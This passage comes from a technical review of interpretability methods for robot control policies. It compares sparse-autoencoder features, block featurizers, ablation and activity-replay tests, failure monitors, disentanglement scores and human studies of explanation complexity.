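If a feature fires 100 times, 93 of them while the bowl is grasped, and the bowl is grasped 400 times in total, precision is 0.93 and recall is about 0.23. A feature can be named after a concept only if precision and recall both reach set minimums. If several concepts qualify, the one with the highest recall is used. The name is then tested again on new recordings, where its precision must be at least 0.9. For OpenVLA, the new recordings included 8 of the 20 starting arrangements and a task that the method had not used.

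Ahmed and colleagues also applied the same rule to single neurons, which tests the one-neuron premise directly. On OpenVLA, the dictionary produced names for both states and decisions, but neurons, single numbers in the residual stream, random directions and the dictionary of an untrained copy produced none. In the action experts of π0.5 and another policy, LingBot-VLA, some single numbers did match movements. Ahmed and colleagues explain that many directions there already follow the action the model is about to output. The one-neuron premise may therefore hold better near the output, where Wang and colleagues chose their neurons, but it held much less well for the robot's state.

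To check whether OpenVLA acts through the named features, Ahmed and colleagues held individual features at a high value while the robot moved. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent. In π0.5, the arm moved along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Holding the feature for movement along +x at a high value reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 per cent. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the way π0.5 encodes decisions and do not consider the name wrong, but an engineer who relied on the name alone would have moved the arm the wrong way.

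The main purpose of these features is to detect failures. At every step, a monitor called MIND records five numbers for each named feature: whether it is on, how often it has been on over three different periods, and how often it has switched. A weighted sum of these numbers gives a failure score. Because the score is a sum, the monitor can calculate each feature's exact contribution. For example, if "gripper closing next" came on early and "gripper near the bowl" never did, the failure is explained by the policy starting to close the gripper too soon.

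The table compares MIND with a monitor that uses all of the layer's responses. Each figure is the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Policy and tasks | All responses | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| π0.5, simulated | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| π0.5, real robot with stove | 0.74 | 0.70 |
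| π0.5, real robot with cups | 0.61 | 0.60 |

In simulation, the named features lose little of the information that indicates failure. On π0.5, they also reduce false alarms from 6 to 3 per cent of successful runs. The real-robot results are too uncertain to rule out chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to operators stopping the arm about two seconds after something went wrong, which left few failing steps in the recordings.

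MIND's explanations are much less reliable than its alarms. A language model turns MIND's record into a short note, which had the right failure type for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. The list of concepts did not cover the phases needed to tell the failures apart. A mechanical rule working from the same record did about as well as the language model, so the writing is not the main problem.

### Features with several dimensions

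Single directions are a poor fit for a factor such as the phase of a gait, which needs both a sine and a cosine. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces each direction with a *block* of several, which are active or inactive together. If block g has b dimensions, its activity is a list z_g of b numbers, and the reconstruction is

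x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G,

where each D_g contains b directions and only the k strongest blocks are non-zero. The length of z_g measures how strongly the feature is present, and its position within the block gives the feature's value. When b is 1, the method is an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

Any rotation of the directions within a block leaves the reconstruction and the strength of every block unchanged. The rotation that ruined the score for two neurons therefore makes no difference if A and B belong to the same block. Higgins and colleagues' symmetry definition allows the same freedom.

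One block in the policy MolmoAct2 represents both how far the gripper is open and which side of the gripper an image patch shows. The ordinary autoencoder used two features for this, one for each side. A block in π0.5 varies with the position of the robot's hand in space, although the policy receives joint angles rather than hand position as input. Researchers identified what these blocks represent by colouring the points in each block according to known quantities or by looking at the images that produced them.

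*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* trains block and ordinary autoencoders on the same 52 million token activations from 45,344 episodes. The best three-dimensional block predicted robot state and task progress better than the best ordinary feature, particularly in the middle and later layers. Removing one block also changed the predicted movement more than removing one feature. Both results favour blocks partly because a block has three numbers and an ordinary feature has one.

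The same problem affects a test that made the policy reach for an object other than the one in the instruction. The table gives the average number of blocks or features changed, then how much of the intended change in movement these changes produced in new scenes.

| What the change affects | Blocks | Ordinary features |
|---|---|---|
| Which object the robot looks for | 2.15 / 83.8% | 3.50 / 81.9% |
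| Where it sees each object | 20.40 / 84.6% | 36.25 / 97.3% |
| The target position | 1.00 / 99.7% | 1.00 / 98.2% |

Fewer blocks were needed in the first two rows, but 2.15 blocks contain about 6.5 numbers and 20.40 contain about 61. Blocks are a more compact description only if each one is a single factor. Stronger evidence comes from 60 complete runs on a real robot. Changing about 2.3 blocks made the policy put the other object in the basket 93 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for changing about 2.5 ordinary features.

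One block in π0.5 is active when the robot recovers from a missed grasp. The researchers used this block to find examples of recovery in the training data, then retrained the policy with those examples excluded from learning, which affected only 1.4 per cent of the tokens. After someone closed the gripper too early, the new policy took an average of 12.9 seconds to reopen it, compared with 3.1 seconds for the original policy and 4.3 seconds for one retrained with random exclusions. The new policy still completed all 20 ordinary trials. Recovery from a slip was too rare for Wang and colleagues' trees to capture, but features learned from a large data set can evidently capture such behaviour.

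### Three ways of judging separateness

The three studies of sparse features and Wang and colleagues' study all differ in what they count as a factor and in the evidence they use.

| Study | Factor | Source of the label | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A region where one neuron responds alike | Thresholds from a decision tree | Variance, MIG and modularity |
| Jin and colleagues | A feature that changes at a recurring event | Hand motion, with descriptions from a vision-language model | Success after switching the feature off |
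| Ahmed and colleagues | A feature that fires with a listed concept | A fixed list, checked by a simulator or sensors | Precision and recall on new runs, and holding the feature on |
| *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* | A block of several dimensions | People comparing the block with images and known quantities | Predicting known quantities, and redirecting the robot |

None of this evidence replaces MIG or modularity. High precision shows that a concept is nearly always true when a feature fires, but other concepts may be true at the same moments. If the gripper almost always closes when it is near the bowl, one feature could qualify for both "near the bowl" and "closing next", and it would be given the name with the higher recall. Several features can also share a name without penalty. However, the concepts do not come from the features being tested, which avoids the circularity in Wang and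 colleagues' pseudo-ground-truth factors.

### Dictionary size and sparsity

A common objection to sparse autoencoders is that the experimenter's settings help determine which features appear. For example, the phase of a stride is one factor, and its sine and cosine trace a circle. An autoencoder that may use only one feature at a time has to cover this circle with separate directions. With 4 evenly spaced directions, the reconstruction misses up to half of the squared length, compared with up to 15 per cent for 8 directions and up to 4 per cent for 16. A larger dictionary therefore divides the same phase into more features. If the autoencoder may use two features at a time, three directions are enough to reconstruct every phase perfectly.

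Blocks avoid this division because a single two-dimensional block can hold the whole circle, but someone has to choose the block size. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* tests several sizes and finds that 16-dimensional blocks effectively use only about 5.3 dimensions on average. This suggests that blocks larger than necessary do not fill all the available space, although it does not establish that each block contains only one factor.

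Ahmed and colleagues reply with a test of repeatability. They trained two OpenVLA dictionaries from different random starting points and found that these shared 81 to 83 per cent of their named features. This is good evidence that the features are not products of chance, but both dictionaries came from the same method, so the test reveals little about the effect of the settings. Their other argument, that an earlier result depended on how the analysis was set up, supports the objection. Swann and colleagues had averaged all the tokens in a frame before training, and classified fewer than 1 in 200 OpenVLA features as general, with most firing only in particular scenes or episodes. Ahmed and colleagues encoded each token separately, tested the names on new runs, and found many general features.

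The nominal size of a dictionary can be misleading. Jin and colleagues' OpenVLA dictionaries had 32,768 features for 4,096 numbers, but in layer 16 only about 3 per cent of the features were ever active. That is roughly 1,000 features, fewer than the layer's 4,096 numbers. Their π0.5 dictionaries had exactly as many features as the layers had numbers. If those layers hold more factors than numbers, as assumed in the superposition argument, the dictionaries were too small to give each factor its own feature. Jin and colleagues judge whether a dictionary is good enough by the policy's behaviour, and report that the success rate with reconstructed responses was stable across random starting points.

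None of the main experiments in the three studies tests the effect of dictionary size alone. Ahmed and colleagues' naming rule would make it fairly simple to train dictionaries of several sizes on the same recordings, with several levels of sparsity, and check which concepts are named every time. The number of features per concept would probably change, but a concept that was named every time would be much harder to dismiss as a product of the settings.

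## Whether a separated factor drives the robot's actions

A feature can activate reliably whenever a gripper holds a bowl and still have no effect on what the gripper does next. Anyone who wants to repair a policy needs to know whether its actions depend on the feature. Neuron-response variance, MIG and modularity cannot measure this dependence because they are computed from neuron responses and the world state, without the action.

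### Readable, separate and used

A factor is *readable* if someone can recover it from the network's responses, and *separate* if one part of the network carries it and little else. It is *used* if changing only its value in the responses changes the action.

Suppose a small driving policy receives two independent binary inputs, A and B. A is 1 if the car is left of the lane centre and 0 if it is right of it. B is 1 if the car is fast and 0 if it is slow. Two neurons encode these inputs as either the separated code (A, B) or the mixed code (A + B, A − B), and an output neuron turns their responses into a steering command.

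| Neuron responses | Steering command | Speed readable | Speed separate | Speed used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, B) | First neuron, = A | Yes | Yes | No |
| (A, B) | Sum of both, = A + B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (A + B, A − B) | Half the sum, = A | Yes | No | No |
| (A + B, A − B) | First neuron, = A + B | Yes | No | Yes |

The first two policies have identical neuron responses, so they get identical separateness scores. They differ only in one output weight, which is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. In the third policy, testing neurons one at a time could wrongly suggest that speed affects steering. Both neurons carry speed, and silencing either one changes the steering, but speed has no effect on steering because its effects through the two neurons cancel.

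To tell these cases apart, someone has to change the network's activity or its input and see what the robot does. Observing the policy at work is not enough, because if fast cars tend to be on the left, speed will predict the first policy's steering too.

### Removing neurons from a driving policy

Wang and colleagues removed the eight command neurons of their driving NCP one at a time. The table lists the state variables that each neuron's tree tests and the share of the route the car covered without crashing with that neuron removed. The intact network scored 1.00.

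| Neuron | Variables in its tree | Performance without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Heading, heading error | 0.24 |
| 1 | Heading error | 0.07 |
| 2 | Heading, heading error | 0.09 |
| 3 | Speed, sideways deviation | 1.00 |
| 4 | Speed | 0.97 |
| 5 | Sideways deviation, speed, heading error | 0.29 |
| 6 | Heading, speed, heading error, sideways deviation | 0.03 |
| 7 | None | 1.00 |

In this network, how cleanly a neuron can be described is a poor guide to how much the car's driving depends on it. Neurons 1 and 4 have the cleanest descriptions, since each tree tests a single variable, but the car hardly gets anywhere without neuron 1 and drives almost normally without neuron 4. Removing neuron 6, whose tree tests four variables, impairs the driving most.

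The content of the trees was more informative. Wang and colleagues read the trees and judged that neurons 3, 4 and 7 were probably unimportant, and these turned out to be the three that the car did not need. A random choice of three of the eight neurons would have had a 1 in 56 chance of being right. The prediction also relied on people knowing that a car can follow a lane even if its controller makes little use of its exact speed.

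The policy may still use speed despite this result. Neurons 3 and 4 have nearly identical speed thresholds, so each may compensate when the other is removed. Removing both together would test this. Removing a neuron could also change the policy's speed command without lowering the score, since a car that drove too slowly without crashing would still score 1.00.

The five large drops are also ambiguous. Suppose a neuron's response always lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and the steering command is that response minus 0.7, so the command normally stays between −0.1 and 0.1. If an experimenter sets the neuron to zero, the command becomes −0.7 at every step and the car leaves the road. The crash comes from an output level the network never produced in training, not from the loss of whatever the neuron encoded. Setting the response to its average of 0.7 would remove the information and keep the steering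 centred. Command neurons also feed each other, so removing one gives the rest unfamiliar inputs.

All these numbers come from one trained network on one task. They show that the car needs the outputs of five neurons, but they don't show which factor it needs from each neuron.

### One action and a whole run

Wang and colleagues measured whole runs of about 100 steps. An experimenter could also change a neuron at a single step and compare the robot's next action with and without the change. An original calculation shows that the two tests can disagree badly, because in a closed loop each action affects what the robot observes next.

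Suppose random bumps push a car sideways by about 5 centimetres at each step, and the policy moves it back by half its distance from the lane centre. The car then typically stays within about 6 centimetres of the centre, and a typical correction is 3 centimetres. Removing the neuron responsible for the correction changes the next action by only 3 centimetres, less than the bump at the same step. But the bumps then accumulate, and after 100 steps the car is typically 50 centimetres from the centre.

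A large change to one action can also have a negligible effect on the run. If a fault moves the intact car 20 centimetres to one side at a single step, the policy halves the error at each later step, leaving less than 1 centimetre after five steps.

Testing a single action gives clearer evidence about the network, because the action has not yet affected the robot's body or the road. Testing a whole run is closer to what engineers care about, but the result combines the policy's use of a factor with everything that follows from the changed action.

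### Replaying activity from another task

Setting neurons to zero creates activity that a policy may never produce by itself. To avoid this, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded a policy's activity during a successful run of task A. They then started the same policy on a different task, B, and overwrote the activity in chosen layers with the recording at every time step. In the main test, they overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the action expert at all 50 positions that represent the coming actions.

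They then compared each executed action with the actions of both tasks:

Δ = cos(executed action, action in A) − cos(executed action, action in B),

where cos is 1 for actions in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The *override rate* is the share of time steps with Δ above 0.05, after leaving out near-ties between −0.05 and 0.05. It is 0 if the robot carries on with task B throughout, and 50 per cent if its actions resemble either task equally often.

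| Policy | Tests | Success at task B | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% |

How near-ties are treated matters a good deal for X-VLA, where they make up 60 per cent of the steps. With ties included, the rates for the top three policies range from 52.8 to 99.6 per cent. SmolVLA's 52.1 per cent is the average of 78.6 per cent from overwriting its action expert, which sent the arm to the wrong places, and 25.6 per cent from overwriting its vision-language backbone, after which the robot mostly stalled until time ran out.

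Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies contain movement programs tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace. They use this to explain why such policies often fail when someone moves an object by a few centimetres. The 99.6 per cent result for π0.5 is weaker evidence than it appears. The model's action expert has 18 layers, so layers 16 and 17 are apparently the last two, counting from zero. Once the recording replaces them, hardly any information from the new scene can reach the output. Replaying these layers is therefore close to replaying the recorded movements, which would lead to the old position in any policy.

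A test on a UR10e, a real robot arm, has the same difficulty. With the recording injected, the arm performed the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It did so in none of the 49 runs without injection and in 1 of 48 with a random change of the same size. Grant and colleagues then moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres. With the recording injected, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs. Without it, the arm went to the new position, so the policy normally used what the camera showed.

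An experiment by Grant and colleagues on π0.5's backbone provides better evidence of use. They gave the policy an empty instruction and injected backbone activity from a run with the correct instruction. The table shows success rates on three sets of LIBERO tasks, with 50 runs per set.

| Tasks | Correct instruction | Empty instruction | Empty, with injected activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 90% | 6% | 80% |
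| Object | 92% | 22% | 70% |
| Spatial | 88% | 62% | 78% |

The gain on the Spatial tasks could be chance, but the other two gains are far too large to be explained by chance. The policy still had to turn the injected activity into movements, so its later layers must have used the goal contained in that activity. But the injection covered every layer of the backbone, so this result does not show that the goal is a separate factor. A narrower edit, made only at the positions of the instruction's words, restored the choice of goal in four of the five policies, while random edits and edits taken from the wrong task did not.

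Switching off single features from a sparse autoencoder gave less consistent results. It had no effect for 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the policy. Grant and colleagues attribute this to several features representing the same concept, the same problem as with the two speed neurons but on a larger scale. In most layers of the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T, however, switching off a feature lowered success by at least 50 percentage points for at least 40 per cent of the tested combinations. A large drop in these layers may reflect how fragile the layer is more than the concept the feature is labelled with.

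### Changing only the instruction

An experimenter can also leave the network unchanged and vary one factor in its input. The instruction is a good factor to change because rewording it does not move anything in the scene.

Grant and colleagues gave policies six kinds of prompt, including the correct one, an empty one and a negated one. A linear classifier identified the kind of prompt from the policies' late layers with over 99 per cent accuracy. But when π0.5 was told *not* to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 runs. The classifier's accuracy is limited evidence that the layers encode a prompt's meaning, since an empty prompt differs from a full sentence in many ways besides meaning.

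Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested meaning more directly. In each of ten simulated and six real scenes, they kept the objects and the robot's starting position fixed and asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. Two of the policies were VLAs, and the other two, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, were *world-action models*, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot went for an object, then the share in which it completed the task with that object.

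| Policy | Setting | Requested object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulated | 13.0% / 11.5% | 86.5% / 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulated | 1.3% / 0.5% | 96.5% / 90.9% |
| FastWAM | Simulated | 0.5% / 0.0% | 98.3% / 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulated | 1.8% / 1.3% | 96.3% / 84.4% |
| π0.5 | Real | 10.8% / 5.8% | 80.8% / 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real | 4.2% / 3.3% | 94.2% / 90.8% |

Each simulated scene contained six objects, so a robot choosing at random would have gone for the requested one in about 17 per cent of runs. All four policies did worse. Jiang and colleagues point out that robot data sets often pair each scene with a single target. A policy trained on such data can work out the task from the scene alone, so training does little to make it rely on the object's name.

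The policies did respond to language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success fell from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent on the Object tasks and from 98.0 to 11.7 per cent on the Goal tasks. Grant and colleagues also found that policies needed the instruction more on the Goal tasks, where the scene alone doesn't show which task to do. The instruction therefore affects whether the robot performs well, but the object name in it rarely determines which object the robot picks up. The claim that a policy "uses language" can be tested only if it specifies what the language is supposed to change.

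Jiang and colleagues also looked at single predictions with a *layerwise action lens*. It takes the activity at an intermediate layer l and denoising step s (one of the repeated refinements that produce an action) and passes it directly to the policy's output stage. For a changed instruction q, the deviation is

D = (1/d) ‖â_q − â_orig‖²,

where â_q and â_orig are the predictions with the changed and original instructions, for the same image, and d is the number of action values. In all four policies, random sentences generally changed the predictions most. Naming another object in the scene came second, and naming an object that was not there changed them least.

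So the new name does affect the computation of actions, even though the arm still goes to the original object. Both can be true because D is a squared distance, which measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a prediction can change considerably without moving towards the requested object. Jiang and colleagues also stress that intermediate predictions are not the actions the robot carries out. The closed loop may add to the effect, because once the arm has started towards the original object, the next image looks more like the training examples for that object.

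Linear classifiers could recover the requested object from the policies' activity with high accuracy, so the policies still encoded its name. However, the attention linked to that name could remain on the original object, so the policy connected the right word to the wrong part of the image.

A good score under altered instructions can be equally hard to interpret. *La-JEPA* (Clémente, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that the evaluation program of LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO with altered scenes, added stray settings to the end of most instructions. After the correction, Fast-WAM's score rose from 51.5 to 70.8 per cent, while another policy, NowWAM, stayed at 86.2. NowWAM may be good at picking out the relevant words, or it may hardly depend on them. Asking it for a different object would help to show which explanation is right.

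### Training without a component

All the tests so far change a policy after training. Clémente and colleagues instead left out one component, retrained the policy and compared the results. Their policy, La-JEPA, learns to predict features of future camera images while it learns to act.

The policy makes these predictions only during training, and even then it cannot use them to choose actions. The finished policy therefore has no predictions to remove, but training without them lowered success on all four sets of tests, as the table shows. The first row gives success rates and the next two give losses in percentage points. RoboTwin is another collection of simulated manipulation tasks, which Clémente and colleagues ran with both clean and randomised scenes.

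| | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin, clean | RoboTwin, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.9% | 79.5% | 85.6% | 33.1% |
| Without future prediction | −2.2 | −4.5 | −4.8 | −2.9 |
| With a different image code | −1.4 | −10.7 | −13.7 | −28.4 |

This happens because prediction and action share a representation of the current images. Learning to predict changes that representation, and the actions still benefit after prediction is removed. A policy can therefore need a component during training but not afterwards. The loss of 2.9 points is the least certain of the four, because the full method's score in randomised scenes varied by 2.2 points between training runs.

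The last row concerns the difference between information that can be read from a representation and information the policy uses. La-JEPA normally receives its images through V-JEPA 2.1, a network trained to predict the features of hidden parts of a video. Clémente and colleagues replaced this network's output with a video generator's code, which is designed to reconstruct images accurately. They note that such codes retain accurate information, but that much of their capacity goes to pixel detail that control does not require. The facts the robot needs may well be recoverable from the generator's code, but the policy learned to act on them much less successfully.

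The size of the loss also depended heavily on the test. On ordinary LIBERO, the choice of code made a difference of only 1.4 points, which might have seemed unimportant without other tests. Wang and colleagues likewise tested the removal of the driving network's speed neurons only under the usual driving conditions, so the effect may differ under others.

### Scores with a built-in intervention

A removal test gives one number for performance and doesn't directly measure side effects. An engineer who wants to soften a car's braking also needs to know whether the change would affect its steering. DUSDi's disentanglement score measures such side effects for skill variables, which the experimenter can set directly. For a part inside a network, the closest example of such a measure comes from research on people.

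In *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling*, Schrum, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) modelled 95 drivers over 1,545 laps in a racing simulator. Their model, SAIL, assigns each driver a list of numbers divided into six parts, one each for vehicle handling, gaze control, know-how, control inputs, physical ability and perceptual ability. It uses this list to predict the driver's laps as a blend of novice and expert laps.

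The *targeted change index* then works by exchange. The experimenter replaces one part of a driver's list, say gaze control, with the same part from another driver, keeps the other five and predicts the lap again. The index is high if the predicted lap changes mainly in the features that belong to the exchanged part. In its simplest form, such an index would be

(change in the targeted features) ÷ (change in all features).

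If an exchange changes the targeted features by 0.9 in total and all the others by 0.1, the result is 0.9.

Schrum and colleagues report two companion scores. The *alignment ratio* compares how well each part predicts its own skill measurements with how well it predicts the others. It measures readability and separateness without any intervention. The *relative influence ratio* compares how strongly a feature responds to changes in its own part with how strongly it responds to changes in the other parts. The table gives the racing results for SAIL and three of the six alternatives. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it.

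| Model | Alignment ratio | Targeted change index | Relative influence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 3.25 | 0.93 | 2.11 |
| SAIL trained without exchanges | 1.24 | 0.89 | 1.76 |
| Autoencoder guided by skill measurements | 2.40 | 0.63 | 1.56 |
| Plain autoencoder | 1.05 | 0.78 | 1.61 |

The guided autoencoder has a much better alignment ratio than the plain one, so its parts match the intended skills more closely when someone only reads them. But when someone intervenes by exchanging a part of the list, the plain autoencoder shows the more selective effect on the predicted lap. An engineer who wanted to change one thing at a time would therefore pick the wrong autoencoder if they relied on the alignment ratio alone.

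SAIL does only slightly better than the version trained without exchanges on the targeted change index, with standard errors of 0.06 and 0.10. In a second study of 13 baseball players, the models scored nearly the same on the index. The seven values ranged from 0.128 to 0.146, with standard errors of 0.010 to 0.023.

These exchanges also took place only inside a model of the drivers. Experimenters cannot transfer gaze control from one driver to another, so the index measures how selectively the model's predictions change. With a robot, an experimenter could make the exchange in the robot itself, by replacing the response of one neuron or block with its response from another run and recording how the robot behaves.

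A robot version would have to specify how long after the exchange to measure the changes. Suppose a car's speed normally varies by 1 metre per second and its sideways position by 0.2 metres, and the experimenter measures each change in these units. An exchange that targets speed makes the car 1 metre per second faster. At the first step the position has not changed, so the simple index is 1. Two seconds later, in a bend, the faster car has drifted outwards by 0.2 metres. Both features have now changed by one unit, so the index is 0.5, although the network's steering may not have changed. Comparing the index at the first action with its value later in the run would help distinguish a mixed representation from the ordinary effects of physics.

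## Whether the scores track human understanding

Wang and colleagues present their scores as measures of interpretability, and a policy is interpretable only if people can understand it. They argue that networks with more separate neurons have shorter explanations, and that people find shorter explanations easier to use. If both claims hold, a higher score should mean a more interpretable policy. They test the claim about length on their own six network designs. They support the claim about people mainly with an experiment by Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, and add a small study in which ten people predicted how a car would steer.

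### Separate neurons and short explanations

A neuron's explanation is its list of decision paths. *Explanation size* has a vertical part, the number of paths per neuron, and a horizontal part, the number of conditions per path. *Cognitive chunks* are new concepts a reader has to take in, which Wang and colleagues measure by counting new symbols in the logic program. In practice this seems to mean the number of different state variables in a neuron's tree. The eight trees of the driving NCP use 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, 3, 4 and 0 variables, and their average, 1.88, matches the published number of chunks.

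Wang and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between each separateness score and each measure of length. They adjusted the signs so that a positive value means better scores go with shorter explanations. Each cell lists the correlations with paths per neuron, conditions per path and chunks, in that order.

| Score | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | −0.15 / 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.37 / 0.31 / 0.31 |
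| MIG | 0.43 / 0.51 / 0.45 | 0.42 / 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.66 / 0.77 / 0.77 |
| Modularity | −0.11 / 0.16 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.18 / 0.17 | 0.26 / 0.31 / 0.31 |

MIG does best in every column except the number of paths in HalfCheetah, where variance does better. Modularity is only weakly related to length on every task, so the argument from short explanations gives little reason to use it.

The driving correlations are the highest, and they come from just six networks, one per design. The next table lists these networks from highest to lowest MIG.

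| Network | Paths per neuron | Conditions per path | Chunks per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 4.12 | 2.00 | 1.88 |
| LSTM | 4.25 | 2.06 | 2.38 |
| GRU | 3.88 | 1.94 | 1.75 |
| ODE-RNN | 5.25 | 2.24 | 2.75 |
| CfC | 5.50 | 2.43 | 3.00 |
| Fully connected | 4.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |

For n networks, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n (n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a network's two ranks. The NCP is first by MIG and second by conditions per path, so its d is 1. The squared differences for all six networks add up to 8, which gives ρ = 1 − 48/210, or 0.77. If MIG had nothing to do with length, a correlation at least this strong in one direction or the other would still occur about one time in ten. With six networks, it takes 0.89 to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. The driving result is therefore suggestive at best, and MIG was also the best of three scores, which makes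 a lucky result more likely.

The other two tasks have five training runs per design. No ranking of the six HalfCheetah averages could produce the published coefficients, so those coefficients probably cover all 30 runs, and the pendulum coefficients probably do too. With 30 independent runs, correlations of 0.4 to 0.5 would be significant, but runs of the same design have a lot in common. Ranking the six HalfCheetah designs by their averages gives correlations of only 0.03, 0.35 and 0.26 for MIG, and all three become negative without the NCP. In driving, the correlations stay between 0.6 and 0.8 without the NCP.

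Wang and colleagues also suggest that the scores correlate more strongly with explanation length in more complex tasks. The correlations for variance and modularity rise from the pendulum to HalfCheetah, but those for MIG hardly change. The correlations are higher in driving, but they come from a much smaller set of networks.

The scores and the explanation sizes also come from the same trees, which is a more basic problem. Stronger pruning alone raised every design's MIG on the pendulum, so runs with small trees could have both a high MIG and a short explanation largely regardless of how separate the neurons are. Scoring the neurons against a list of factors chosen in advance, and using the trees only to measure explanation length, would remove much of this built-in link.

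Short trees can also be uninformative. The driving NCP has a neuron whose tree never splits, so its explanation is the shortest possible, with one path and no chunks, but contains no information about the neuron. Leaving out that neuron raises the NCP's average from 4.1 to 4.6 paths, above the LSTM's 4.25, although the LSTM may have neurons of this kind too. The averages also don't account for the number of neurons. A policy with 128 neurons would count as no harder to understand than one with eight if every neuron had four paths.

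### What slows people down

Lage and colleagues tested how people use *decision sets*, which are lists of rules such as "if it is raining or the alien is grumpy, recommend dairy or vegetables". The rules recommended meals in one version and medicines in the other, both for invented aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked a given one, or decided whether a change in the situation would alter the answer. Of 900 people recruited online, 367 passed the practice questions and remained in the analysis.

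The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for correct answers.

| Change to the rules | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more defined concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Writing concepts out in full instead of naming them | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each outcome | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +0.9 | +1.9 |

New concepts had the largest effect. Going from one to five new concepts added about 24 seconds, while going from two to ten lines added 8 or 9. Repeating conditions had no significant effect. Length had a significant effect for only one of the two topics. Lage and colleagues identify that topic as meals in their text, but the evidence in their table is stronger for medicines. Participants also rated longer rules and rules with more concepts as harder to use.

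None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues suggest this is because they told people to put accuracy first and speed second, so harder rules mainly slowed them down. An engineer with an afternoon to inspect a controller might therefore understand a long explanation as well as a short one, but the extra time would matter much more for a safety operator with two seconds to react.

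The changes Lage and colleagues made also differ from the quantities in the robot study. They lengthened each rule's outcome rather than its conditions, because people could scan the conditions quickly, whereas the horizontal size of a decision path is its number of conditions. Their chunks are combinations of conditions that recur in the rules, such as "rainy and calm", and are sometimes named. Wang and colleagues count state variables instead, so a tree that tests speed and heading has two chunks even though a driver already knows both concepts. Only the number of paths has a close counterpart, the number of lines, and its effect is small. The driving networks range from 3.9 to 5.5 paths per neuron, which at about one second per line is a difference of less than two seconds per neuron.

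A shorter explanation, such as a pruned tree, is not always better, because it leaves things out. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that an earlier study by Kulesza and colleagues found that people formed more accurate ideas of a model when its explanation was complete and correct, even if this made the explanation much more complex.

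Researchers who build readable policies often use similar stand-ins for human judgement. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) measures how long a policy takes to compute an action and how much memory it needs, because studies with people are expensive. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) counts the leaves in the tree, but calls for user studies to find out which measures match human understanding.

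### Checking rules for a robot

Reasoning about an alien's taste for dairy in the rain is easier than reasoning about a robot moving through space. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were written in *signal temporal logic*, which adds time to ordinary logical conditions. A rule can require, for example, that a robot stay away from an opponent throughout the game and reach the flag before a certain step. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could obey them.

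Each person judged 30 cases and got 45 per cent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Since half of the rule sets were valid, someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Many participants leaned toward answering "valid", perhaps because they stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. They were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Missing a possible loss is dangerous in a safety check, which is meant to find the plans that fail.

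Siu and colleagues presented the rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but neither the format nor the complexity of the rules made a significant difference to their accuracy. There was a slight trend towards more errors with more complex rules. People who knew formal logic did somewhat better, but they were very confident in their answers, and equally so whether they were right or wrong.

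This result doesn't carry over directly to decision paths, which describe a single moment and use no temporal logic. Following one path is also easier than considering every plan that a set of rules permits. Siu and colleagues found higher accuracy when they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people compared a formula with one sequence of events, though those participants were students and researchers who already knew the logic. But a safety engineer would need to ask the harder kind of question, such as whether the car stays on the road in every state that a path covers. The result is also a reason for caution about adding temporal logic to the paths, as Wang and colleagues propose. Such paths could describe a slip followed by a recovery, but people might find them much harder to check.

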